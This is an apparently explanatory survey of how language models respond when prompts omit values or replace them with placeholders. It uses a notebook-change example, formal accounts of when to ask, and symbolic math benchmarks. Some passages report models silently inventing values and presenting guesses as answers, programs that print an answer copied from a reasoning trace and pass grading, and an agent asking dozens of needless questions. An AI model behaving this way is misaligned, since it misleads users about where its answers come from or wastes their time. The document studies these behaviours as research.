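# How language models respond when key inputs are replaced by placeholders: carrying the symbol forward, assuming a value, or asking

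## What a model can do when an input is missing

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to write replies to prompts. A prompt often lacks a value that the answer depends on. For example, a customer may ask for a total without giving the price, or a privacy filter may remove a name before the prompt reaches the model. Some prompts contain a placeholder, a symbol or label such as P, T1 or [AMOUNT] that stands where the value should be, while others have nothing in its place. The model has to write something in either case, and a made-up value can look exactly like a real one in the finished answer.

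In a schoolbook problem, Maya buys 12 notebooks at P dollars each and pays with $50. How much change does she get? The price is a missing premise, which is a fact, value or relation that the question omits but a unique answer needs. Without it, the problem is underspecified, meaning that more than one answer is possible. A model can respond in five ways. This classification follows *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which bases a benchmark and a training method on it. Most of the names in the left-hand column are plainer than the paper's.

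| Response | A reply to the notebook question | Name in Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "$14." | Silent hallucination |
| Stated assumption | "You didn't give a price, so I took $3. She gets $14." | Explicit assumption |
| Deferring (carrying the symbol forward) | "50 − 12P dollars, for P up to about 4.17." | Conditional formulation |
| Clarification request | "What does one notebook cost?" | Active elicitation |
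| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to say." | Abstention |

The $14 comes from taking P as 3, since 12 notebooks then cost $36. Three dollars is a reasonable price for a notebook, so Maya can't tell from the reply "$14" alone that the model supplied the price itself. If the model states its assumption, a user who knows that the notebooks cost $2.50 can see that the figure needs redoing. If the model gives the formula instead, the same user can put in 2.5 and get $20.

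A careful deferred answer includes the formula's limit. At a price of 50/12, or about $4.17, the notebooks use up the whole $50, and above that Maya cannot pay. In whole cents, the highest price that works is $4.16, which leaves her eight cents. A deferred answer can also be a set of cases instead of a formula, with one result for prices she can afford and another for prices she can't. "Deferring" here means only keeping the unknown open, though some writing on AI uses it for handing a decision to a person or another system.

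Actual replies can mix the approaches in the table. A model might give the formula and then ask for the price, or assume $3, say so, and add the formula. Tong and colleagues put every reply into exactly one category according to how it ends, so whoever sorts a mixed reply has to use judgement. A stated assumption can also be hard to tell apart from a deferred answer. "If a notebook costs $3, she gets $14" is grammatically conditional, but it gives Maya one number for one invented price, and only the version with P covers other prices.

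A silent assumption can still lead to a correct answer. If the shop did charge $3, "$14" is correct. *RealFin* (2026), a study of financial questions with premises removed, calls this behaviour "implicit assumption completion". It points out that when the model's default happens to give the same answer as the original, complete question, an ordinary marking scheme counts the reply as right, although the question as posed does not support it. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a model had grounds for its answer or guessed well.

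Many studies use fewer categories. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguished three outcomes for research agents, which are models that search the web and write long reports. The agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognising the gap. This scheme has no separate category for a deferred answer. The grading instructions in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) count requests for clarification as abstention, along with expressions of uncertainty and remarks that some context is missing. An "abstention rate" defined this way combines replies that move the conversation forward with replies that end it, so it is not comparable with a rate that covers only refusals.

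### Four ways to withhold a value

The unknown in the notebook question has a name, but in many prompts the missing input is unnamed. How a prompt leaves out an input affects what a model has to do before it can respond well.

Named symbols are the easiest form to recognise. Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, replaced the numbers in a collection of short arithmetic problems with w, x, y and z. They chose these letters because school mathematics usually uses them, and because models tended to misread the digit in labels like x1 as a coefficient. A letter in place of a number shows that a value is missing and suggests how to respond, since textbooks (and presumably training data) pair such questions with answers in the same letters. A teacher would accept 50 − 12P as a full answer to the notebook question. Success with symbols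 is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a missing value if no letter marked it.

If the price is deleted outright instead of replaced by a letter, the problem becomes "Maya buys 12 notebooks and pays with $50, so how much change does she get?" The sentence is fluent and has no mark where the price was. To defer, a model must now notice that the price is missing and invent a symbol for it, whereas before it only had to keep the one it was given. Tong and colleagues give a harder example. In a contest of ten problems, a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia attempted every problem and scored 29, so she got seven right. In the altered version, correct answers merely "add points" and incorrect ones subtract them. A deferred answer needs two symbols that are not in the text. If a correct answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, the number correct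 is (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is 7 when *a* is 5 and *b* is 2.

Deleting an input can also turn a task into a different one that is still complete. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a system for removing details from the tasks of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools), give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34. Removing the ages leaves a request for all users, and an agent that carries it out has assumed nothing. Experimenters who delete text have to filter out such cases, or they will fault models for doing the task as written.

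A vague word gives more information than a blank but less than a symbol. In an example from *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. "Some" implies that a number exists, but supplies neither the number nor a name for it. "An undisclosed sum" also implies that somebody knows the figure and has withheld it. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents may often miss vague wording more easily than a complete absence. A phrase like "the file" seems to refer to something definite, so the agent picks a file and carries on, whereas a complete absence may prompt it to ask. Vague wording may still be easier to catch than a deletion when the remaining words look like a gap, as with "some eggs" in a question about how many there are.

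Redaction marks and unfilled template fields come from software. Companies that send personal data to a model may first run it through a filter that replaces real values with labels. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that write [PERSON_1] or [PHONE_NUMBER_2] and reuse the same label whenever the same text recurs, so that a model can still tell one person from another. Using [REDACTED] for everything would remove that distinction. If both Maya's cash and the notebook price became [REDACTED], a model that treated them as the same unknown would compute *x* − 12*x* and report change of −11*x*. Numbered labels can still split one person into two, because the filter matches text rather than people. A full name becomes [PERSON_1], while the first name alone, later in the text, becomes [PERSON_2].

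A model is often right to copy a redaction mark into its output unchanged, because the software can then replace the mark with the real value. Asking the user for the value would defeat the filter.

An unfilled template field is more likely to be a mistake. Developers write prompts with slots, and the program is supposed to fill each slot before the model sees the text. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, collected 2,163 such templates from open-source applications. About half had a slot for the main material, such as a document, and 43% had slots for short items like a language or a username. When the program fails to fill a slot, the model receives the slot's name instead of its contents. Mao and colleagues did not test that failure, but the most common slot names they found included "text" and "input", which would give a model almost no information about what it should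 have received.

### Underspecified, ambiguous, or unknown to the model

An ambiguous request has more than one reading, each of which might be answerable. Suppose Maya buys two boxes of notebooks for $12 and pays with $50. Her change is $38 if $12 is the price of both boxes, or $26 if it is the price of each. No number is missing, but the sentence's meaning is unclear. Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from underspecification by the step at which each arises. A solver first turns the words into quantities and relations, then solves for the quantity in question. Ambiguity arises in the first step, and underspecification arises in the second, when the relations are clear but a value is missing. A request can be both ambiguous and underspecified.

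In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguity, where the user could clarify their intent, from underspecification, where the user could supply missing facts of the case. They also argue that ambiguity is easier to detect, because the competing readings are present in the wording, while a missing fact leaves no trace and the user seldom knows what the model lacks. This seems right as a tendency but no more, since many readers would settle on $38 for the two boxes without noticing the $26 reading, and a placeholder visibly marks a missing fact.

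*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies ambiguous words and unclear references as kinds of underspecification, along with expressions that lack a necessary component. A finding about "underspecified questions" may therefore come from prompts in which no value is missing.

Simple ignorance differs from a missing input. A model may not know what a first-class US stamp cost on a particular day in 1980, but that question has exactly one answer, which a search would find. The price of Maya's notebooks can't be looked up, because the question doesn't specify which notebooks or which shop. (If it specified both, the model might simply not know the price.) Tong and colleagues make a related point about retrieval, the practice of giving a model outside documents to draw on. Retrieval can supply facts, they argue, but it does not train a model to notice that a prompt fails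 to determine an answer. "I don't know" fits ignorance and a missing input equally well, so researchers who record only those words cannot tell which one the model was responding to.

### Reasoning models and the pull toward a definite answer

Much of the research concerns reasoning models, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes as models trained to write an extensive reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace is ordinary text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer, while a reasoning model lists pencil, coffee beans and candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. Special tags often separate the trace from the answer, as *Large Language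 Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) explains, so software can handle each separately.

A model might also note in its reasoning trace that no price is given and that $3 seems plausible, then answer only "$14". This is still a silent assumption, because the reply to the user leaves out the invented price. The trace is also not a dependable record of where a number came from. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the best-known published training methods mainly reward a correct final answer, which encourages traces that help reach that answer but doesn't require them to derive it validly.

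The same kind of reward may push models toward definite answers. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They favour questions with one checkable answer because a program can mark them. If the answer key says 14, the reply "14" is rewarded, and a formula, a question to the user or an admission of doubt gets nothing. If every training question is complete, the model is never rewarded for asking or abstaining, so when it is unsure, a guess with even a small chance of matching the key has a better expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Among the evaluations it reviewed on popular leaderboards, only one gave any credit for indicating uncertainty, and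 the credit was minimal.

This argument about incentives doesn't establish how strong the effect is. Developers also train models on human ratings of their replies, and a rater may well prefer a sensible question about the price to a confident "$14".

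## Formal accounts of missing values and of when to ask

The best reply to Maya's problem may be a question, a formula or a guess, depending on what the prompt leaves open and how much a mistake would harm her. Researchers have described what a prompt leaves open using constraint satisfaction, a branch of computer science in which a solver looks for values that obey a set of rules, as in a sudoku. Li and colleagues applied it to prompts that need only one more value to determine the answer, and Huang and colleagues extended it to prompts that may need several.

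### Missing values as unsolved variables

A constraint satisfaction problem has five parts. The variables are the quantities in the problem, and each has a domain, the set of values it could take. The constraints are the relations between variables. The observed values are the ones given in the prompt, and the target is the variable to solve for. In Maya's problem, the variables are the number of notebooks, the price P of each notebook, her cash and her change R. P can be any positive amount in whole cents. The constraints are that R equals her cash minus the number of notebooks times P, and that R can't be negative. The observed values are 12 notebooks and $50 in cash, and the target is R.

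The feasible space is the set of all complete assignments that fit both the constraints and the observed values. Maya's problem has 416 such assignments, including P = 3 with R = 14 and P = 2.50 with R = 20. The largest possible P is 4.16, with R = 0.08. The target counts as known if it has the same value in every feasible assignment. Here it has 416 different values, so the problem is underspecified.

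A sufficient set is a set of unknowns whose values determine the target, whatever those values are. The price alone is a sufficient set for Maya's problem. If the total bill were also a variable, it would be sufficient on its own too, and asking for the total would work as well as asking for the price of one notebook. In Huang and colleagues' sense, a sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set of unknowns is sufficient. The size of a minimal sufficient set, k, is the problem's degree of underspecification. Maya's problem has k = 1, and Olivia's contest, which lacks both the points for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, has k = 2.

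QuestBench covers only problems with one unknown (*k* = 1). Li and colleagues reason that a problem with *k* unknowns becomes a one-unknown problem after *k* − 1 good questions, so a model's accuracy with one unknown should be an upper limit on its accuracy with more. A solver can find the right question by working backwards from the target. For example, Maya's change depends on the number, the price and the cash, and only the price is missing, so the solver should ask for the price. A solver could also test variables at random. If there are *n* variables and *s* of them would each settle the answer, this takes (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1) tries on average. The problem about Janet's eggs has three variables (eggs at the start, eggs eaten, eggs left) and one that would settle it, so a random search takes two tries on average.

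With several unknowns, a model also has to judge when it has learned enough to stop asking. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. The hidden animal can swim, and it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Suppose the player can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these traits separate all four animals. Without the question about feathers, for instance, the penguin and the turtle look the same. So k is 3, and a player may need all three questions. But if the animal is a shark, asking about gills identifies it immediately, because none of the others has them.

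Huang and colleagues say that identifying the penguin takes all three questions. By their own definition it takes only one, since no other animal on the list has feathers. The turtle is the hard case because some sharks also lay eggs, so the player has to rule out gills, confirm that it lays eggs and rule out feathers.

The degree k is also the number of questions a player needs if all of them must be chosen in advance. A player who chooses each question based on the last answer sometimes needs fewer. Suppose the shark is a hammerhead, which bears live young. If the player first asks whether the animal lays eggs, the answer leaves either the penguin and the turtle or the shark and the dolphin, and one more question separates either pair. Two questions are therefore always enough, although k is still 3.

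Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their account simplifies by assuming that every question costs the same and that every problem can be settled by some set of answers. In practice, a medical test costs more than a question to the patient, and the missing fact may not be known to anyone.

### Answers as functions of the unknown

A deferred answer gives the result as a function of the missing value. Maya's function, R = 50 − 12P, is short enough to be a good reply.

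When the unknowns enter through rules rather than arithmetic, the answer may have to be a list of cases instead of a formula. In the animal game, the list is short. An animal with gills is a shark, and one with neither gills nor eggs is a dolphin. An egg-layer without gills is a penguin if it has feathers and a turtle if it doesn't. But each extra yes-or-no unknown can double the number of cases. Three unknowns allow up to eight cases and ten allow up to 1,024, and a reader would find a question easier to deal with than a list that long.

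People make a similar trade-off between answering and asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants who had no idea what kind of drink the customer wanted were more likely than those with a strong hint to list everything when the bar had only a few drinks, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted when it had many.

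In some problems, the answer is a constant function of the missing value. Suppose Maya wants to know whether $50 is enough for twelve notebooks, and the prompt doesn't give their price but says that no notebook in the shop costs more than $4. Twelve notebooks then cost at most $48, so the answer is yes at every possible price. Because the target is already known, asking for the price would waste her time.

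Whether a gap matters can depend on what the user wants from the answer. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built planning tasks in which a person holds facts that the planning agent's records omit or get wrong. In one task, about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at either price. A manager therefore needs the true price to forecast profit but not to choose the blend. The price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best blend.

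Database researchers worked on answers of this kind well before language models. *Conditional Tables in practice* (2013) describes a system that stores an unknown entry as a variable and attaches to each row the condition under which it holds. A search can defer the answer by returning rows with their conditions, or it can return only the certain answers, the rows that belong in the result whatever the unknown values are. Standard commercial databases instead store a blank marker, the null, and handle it less well. A search for employees whose manager either is or isn't Ella should return everyone, but it leaves out those whose manager is null.

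### Conclusions that depend on missing context

Constraint satisfaction takes the domains as given, though people can disagree about which values to count as possible. In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem for models that read part of a computer program, using an account they call completion semantics.

Their main example is a three-line function in the programming language C that receives a record with a field called *a*. The function saves the location that *a* refers to, overwrites the whole record with zeros, and then returns the first number at the saved location. The question is whether it always returns zero. The prompt leaves out the definition of the record (a "struct" in C), and *a* could naturally be an array or a pointer. If *a* is an array, its numbers sit inside the record, so the overwriting clears them and the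 function returns zero. If *a* is a pointer, the record holds only the address of numbers stored elsewhere. The overwriting erases that address but not the numbers, and the function uses its saved copy of the address to return the first number, whatever it is.

A completion is the fragment plus the code added to make it a whole program. A completion model (which is not a language model) is the set of completions that count as admissible. Liu and colleagues call a claim locally true if it holds in every admissible completion, locally false if it holds in none, and realizable if it holds in at least one. If both definitions of the record are admissible, "the function always returns zero" is realizable but not locally true. One admissible completion in which the program fails is enough to support a bug report, but a claim that the code is safe must hold in all of them.

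Whether a claim about incomplete code is correct can depend on which completions are allowed. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received an AI-written report that one function might copy too much text into a 40-byte space. The function first checks the length that another routine, not included in the fragment, gives for the text. An overflow could happen only if that routine gave the wrong length or left out the marker that ends the text. For example, it might return 40 characters with no end marker and give their length as 20. Such code would compile, so the report is correct if every program that compiles is allowed. It is wrong if routines have to do what their names and outputs suggest, as the real one does.

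Liu and colleagues tested the idea by having an agent built on GPT-5.4 write completions that would make a bug report true, then running them. The agent succeeded for 43 of 50 real vulnerabilities. For 12 false reports about cURL, it produced only four such completions, all of which relied on unrealistic assumptions, and none after the researchers added the relevant context to the prompt. The prompts lacked surrounding code, but the same reasoning applies to missing numbers.

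For Maya, "$14" is correct only if the price is $3. "She gets some change" is correct for every price from $1 to $4, so it is safe if only ordinary notebook prices are admissible. This account also distinguishes two errors that people often call hallucination: reasoning badly from an assumption the user shares, and reasoning correctly from one the user would reject.

### When a question is worth its cost

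Suppose a model has a default for the missing value, and the default is right with probability *q*. If it is wrong, the user suffers a loss *L*. Asking costs the user *c* in time and attention, and the reply removes the error. The expected loss from using the default is (1 − *q*)*L*, so asking is better when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*.

When a mistake has a loss of *L* = 10 and a question has a loss of *c* = 1, the model should ask if *q* is 0.8, because the default's expected loss is 2. If *q* is 0.95, the expected loss is only 0.5, so the model should use the default and say so. The threshold is *q* = 1 − *c*/*L* = 0.9. If *L* were 100, the threshold would be 0.99, and the model should ask even when it is 95% sure.

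This rule is a simple case of the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. The value of a question is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models estimate this for several candidate questions, subtract a penalty for asking, and ask the user the best one only if the difference was positive. Their tests included guessing an animal, where a correct guess was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a patient, where it was worth 10. If a model is 90% sure in both cases, guessing loses 0.1 points on average for the animal and a full point for the diagnosis. With a half-point penalty for a question that would settle the matter, the model should ask only about the patient, and no single confidence threshold would produce both decisions.

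Here *q* must be the chance that the answer would stand, which can be much higher than the chance that the guessed value is exact. A guess of $3 for the notebooks is probably off by some cents, but $50 may well still be enough at the true price. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) discusses a measure of this called the same-decision probability, the chance of making the same decision after learning the unknown values. It also gives an example in which learning either of two facts alone would not change the conclusion, but learning both could. A model that checks unknowns one at a time could therefore wrongly treat a missing value as unimportant.

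Often nobody has a good estimate of *q*. Tang and colleagues measure the importance of a missing fact without one. For every possible plan, they compute how far it would fall short of the best plan if the fact held and if it didn't, and keep the larger shortfall. The fact's regret is the smallest of these across all plans. If one plan is best either way, as with the price of glucose syrup, the regret is zero and there is no need to ask. For maltose it is 0.093, so any recipe chosen without the true price risks a profit at least 9.3% below the best available. However, the method gives a far-fetched possibility as much weight as a likely one.

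Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether people ask more when a mistake would be more serious. Participants read requests such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets, where opening the wrong one hardly matters, or breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, where a mistake matters a lot. They were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, as the rule predicts, but this effect was smaller than the effect of having any doubt at all. Adding a third possible cabinet made no detectable difference to asking, though it makes a guess less likely to be right. Participants behaved as if they were following something closer to "if unsure, ask".

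The simple rule also assumes that a wrong guess is final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) allows for a user who sees the result and corrects it. Suppose a correction adds a loss of 2, with *q* = 0.8, *L* = 10 and *c* = 1 as before. If the user catches every mistake, acting first has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. If the user misses half of them, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.2, and asking is better again. A user has little chance of correcting an assumption they can't see, so acting on a stated assumption can be the right choice when acting on a silent one isn't.

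Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their method asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, but the users were simulated. Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with 19 real people. After an agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Repeated attempts made up for much of the missing information. With up to two revisions, the share of unworkable plans in the sessions with people fell from 32.9% to 7.6%.

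### Whether the responses have a fixed order

Tong and colleagues rank the five responses in the same order for every problem. Their training method gives a reply 1 point for asking, 0.6 for deferring, 0.3 for abstaining, −0.3 for a stated assumption and −1 for a silent one. They put asking first because it does most to obtain the missing information, and deferring second because it keeps the useful reasoning without inventing anything. Abstaining is safe, but they give it a lower reward so that models don't give a general refusal when they could say something more helpful. They based the scores on preference, not on measurements of what users gain or lose.

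Good reasons support this order in training. With a fixed score, nobody has to estimate *q*, *L* and *c* for 120,000 practice problems. Many missing premises in mathematics also have no sensible default. For example, nothing about Olivia's contest suggests that a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. In that case *q* is close to zero, and the expected-cost rule also favours asking. And if a stated assumption earned a reward, a model might learn to attach "assuming" to any guess.

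As a general rule for replies, though, the order is too rigid. If a user asks at what temperature water boils, the answer depends on air pressure, which the question omits. For most users, the best reply is "100°C at sea level," which answers the question with a stated assumption. The fixed ranking places that reply below "There isn't enough information to say" and places a question about the user's altitude highest.

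Deferring can also be better than asking. If Maya hasn't been to the shop yet, she can't say what a notebook costs, but she can use the formula when she gets there. Even if she knows the price, working out 50 − 12P may take her less effort than another exchange of messages.

When to abstain also depends on the losses from each mistake, as *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows for robots that must carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The problem there is instructions that are ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, rather than missing numbers. In Derner's table, carrying out an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 5 and asking about a clear one has a loss of 1. If those are the only two possibilities, the robot should act once it is more than 5/6 sure that the instruction is clear. Doubling the loss from asking lowers that threshold to 5/7. If the instruction is instead either clear or impossible,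 refusing is better than asking once the probability that it is impossible exceeds 3/4. More generally, a question is worth asking only if the loss from asking, plus the expected loss from the robot's decision after the reply, is lower than the expected loss from acting or refusing immediately.

Derner's method had an average loss of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler approaches, one of which put the table of losses in the model's prompt. Derner scored every method with the same table that his method uses to decide, which gives his method an advantage. Still, the result suggests that calculating with the losses works better than only putting them in the prompt.

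Rewarding a model for asking, without penalizing needless questions, could also make it ask too often. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a language agent that turned written briefs for engineering designs into specifications for software. When allowed to ask questions, the agent corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. By those figures, allowing questions is worthwhile only if a misreading does more harm than about seven and a half needless questions, which is likely for a bridge and less likely for a shelf bracket.

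In the same study, when the agent was not allowed to ask questions, it mentioned an assumption in its notes for five of the six wrong specifications and 19 of the 41 right ones. About one in five specifications with a stated assumption was therefore wrong, compared with one in 23 of the others. This suggests that a reviewer with limited time would do well to check the stated assumptions first, though most of them were harmless.

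## Experiments that replace values with symbols

Researchers have replaced the numbers in problems with letters or labels to test whether models can produce deferred answers, such as 50 − 12P for Maya's change. These experiments come closest to the case of a price written as P. In most of them, the prompt makes clear that the answer should be in symbols, so they measure whether a model can carry an unknown through a problem, not whether it would do so unasked.

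### Word problems with letters for numbers

In *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, Gaur and Saunshi replaced the numbers with letters in SVAMP, a collection of 1,000 short arithmetic problems, and tested GPT-3 on 150 of them. They checked each formula the model gave by filling in 20 random sets of values and comparing the results with those of the correct formula, so w + (y + x) counted as the same answer as w + x + y. When the prompt told GPT-3 to think step by step, it got 68.9% right with numbers and 64.2% with letters. The difference is about seven problems out of 150, which is too few to show that letters made the problems harder.

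Cruder marking would have made the gap between numbers and letters look much larger. GPT-3 often put its formula inside a sentence or wrote it in typesetting code, so Gaur and Saunshi used a program to extract it. Without that program, accuracy was 65.9% with numbers and 48.8% with letters. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, had a similar problem when testing whether five models gave the same answer if a quantity appeared as a decimal, a fraction, a percentage or a converted unit. The models' apparently poor results were mostly due to the marking program, which couldn't parse scientific notation written as a multiplication. With better marking, their accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.6%, and they got between 84.8% and 98.1% of problems right in every form.

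Only about half of GPT-3's formulas gave the number that the model had found for the numeric version of the same problem. Gaur and Saunshi then showed the model the numeric problem and its solution before the lettered version, and told it to make its new answer match the earlier one if the two differed. Accuracy with letters rose to 71.7%, slightly above its accuracy with numbers.

Working with numbers also helps physics students. *Unpacking Symbolic Equations in Introductory Physics* (2015) describes interviews with thirteen students who tried a problem in symbols first. Students who failed it could often solve the numeric version immediately afterwards, find their earlier mistake and give the right answer. Maya's formula is also easier to find after working out that 50 − 12 × 3 is 14. A model that tries out a price in its reasoning trace has therefore made a silent assumption only if its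 reply depends on that price.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models' ability to write a formula separately from their ability to calculate its value. CoT, or chain of thought, means written reasoning steps. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. Depending on the task, a model had to give the pay in dollars, evaluate 12 × (50/60), or write x × (y/60) for a version with letters in place of the numbers. Many of the problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems that take two to eight steps.

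When Llama 3 8B, a small model, had to answer immediately, it wrote the correct formula for 45.7% of GSM8K problems with letters in place of numbers, compared with 56.7% when it could write out its steps. On the original numeric problems, writing out the steps raised its accuracy by 64.8 percentage points, so its accuracy was at most 35.2% without the steps and at least 64.8% with them. The model therefore did better with letters than with numbers when it had to answer immediately, but worse when it could write out its steps. Across four models, writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 points for numeric answers and 6.7 points for formulas in letters.

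Cheng and colleagues also examined how the models' layers process these problems. In one-step problems, the middle layers of Llama 3 8B determined which operation to use, and later layers did the calculation. When the researchers copied the middle-layer state from a lettered problem with the answer x − y into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 2. The model had apparently represented subtraction in a form that worked for both letters and numbers, which may be why accuracy on simple problems drops so little when letters replace the numbers.

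### University mathematics and physics

In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) tested harder mathematics by adding coefficients, either letters or numbers, to 100 university-level problems. For example, the integral of x²eˣ becomes the integral of x²e^(Fx), and the answer becomes e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³. The method of solution is the same, and setting F to 1 restores the original problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, working without code.

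| Model | Original problems | Letters added | Numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 |

Adding coefficients, whether letters or numbers, made the problems harder, but which kind was harder depended on the model. Shalyt and colleagues tested 18 set-ups, with some models run both with and without code. Twelve set-ups did better with letters, and six, all using OpenAI models, did better with numbers. The gap was never more than 6.3 points.

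In principle, a model that can solve the lettered version can solve the numeric one by replacing the numbers with letters, solving, and putting the numbers back. The lower numeric scores suggest that many models don't reliably do this. However, the numeric average includes coefficients of up to ten digits, which are hard to handle without a calculator. When Shalyt and colleagues compared letters with one-digit numbers, letters were harder. The effect of a symbol therefore depends partly on the number it replaces, and replacing the price of a $3 notebook probably makes the problem slightly harder.

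Some models introduce symbols without being given any. Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, studied textbook physics problems that gave every value. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, usually rearranged the equations in symbols and put in the numbers at the end. DeepSeek-V3, which is more of a chat model, usually put in the numbers at the start and calculated step by step. R1 got 75.9% of the problems right and V3 got 59.5%, and working in symbols was more common in R1's correct solutions than in its incorrect ones. This doesn't show that symbols caused the higher accuracy, because the models' training also differed. But a model that derives a formula before putting in numbers could give that formula as its answer if a value were missing.

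Some tests called "symbolic" never show the model a placeholder. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turns competition problems into templates, for instance by replacing the 4 in |1 + z + z²| = 4 with VAR_X, then fills in several numbers and asks the model to solve each version. GSM-Symbolic, which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines with 20 open-weight models, also fills in its templates before the model sees them. These tests check whether a model can solve a problem in general or only with familiar numbers.

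In *ABench-Physics* (2025), accuracy fell by 22.5% on average when the constants in physics problems changed, which the paper attributes to pattern matching in place of stable algebra. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such drops may instead occur because the new numbers cause more arithmetic errors. In either case, the model has every value it needs, so the results provide little evidence about how it handles missing ones.

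### Hiding the values from a model that writes a program

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) also uses placeholders, but to stop models from working out answers that they should leave to a program. The paper studies models as formalizers, which translate a problem into a program that a computer then runs to find the answer. The program can search the possibilities systematically, whereas a model reasoning in words may make a mistake.

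Models asked to write a program to solve a problem often solved it in words anyway. Amonkar and colleagues collected 2,000 reasoning traces and programs from three reasoning models working on calendars, meeting itineraries, logic puzzles and block-stacking. They define solver-like behaviour as text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for whatever the program is supposed to find, such as the time of a meeting. Restating the problem or planning the code doesn't count. A separate language model labelled the paragraphs and agreed with a human on 103 of the 110 that were checked. Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of their tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

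Most of this work was wasted, because the program usually found the answer again itself. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 of those printed an answer without calculating it. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that only printed an answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. When the trace's answer was right, both kinds of program usually passed, so grading the output didn't distinguish them.

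Amonkar and colleagues then replaced every name, day, clock time, duration and place with a placeholder such as Person1, Day1, T1, D1 or L1. The program received the real values only when it ran, in a table called VALUES. They also shuffled the numbering, so T1 wasn't necessarily earlier than T2.

In one calendar problem, Person1 and Person2 have to meet for D1 minutes during working hours, which run from T3 to T5. Person1 is free all day, and Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. If these busy periods are in order and don't overlap, a person could write the answer by hand. The meeting can start at T2 if the gap between T2 and T4 is at least D1, and otherwise at T6 if enough of the day is left. If Person1 had appointments too, nobody could tell from the labels how the two calendars fit together, and the list of cases would quickly grow long. A program can compare the times once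 it has them, without listing every case in advance. Like 50 − 12P, the program is a deferred answer that works for values its author hasn't seen.

The experiment used the calendar and itinerary problems, 100 of each, and two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model wrote programs in ordinary Python and in Z3, where the program states constraints and a solver finds values that satisfy them. This design gave 800 comparisons with the original prompts. The tokens spent on solver-like behaviour fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, and the share of traces with any such behaviour fell from 94% to 15%.

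Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points when the values were hidden, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 5.9, so there may have been no real change. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on itineraries in Python, from 66% to 82%. There, the model solved 28 problems with placeholders that it had failed without them. In 13 of these, the original program had taken its answer from the trace.

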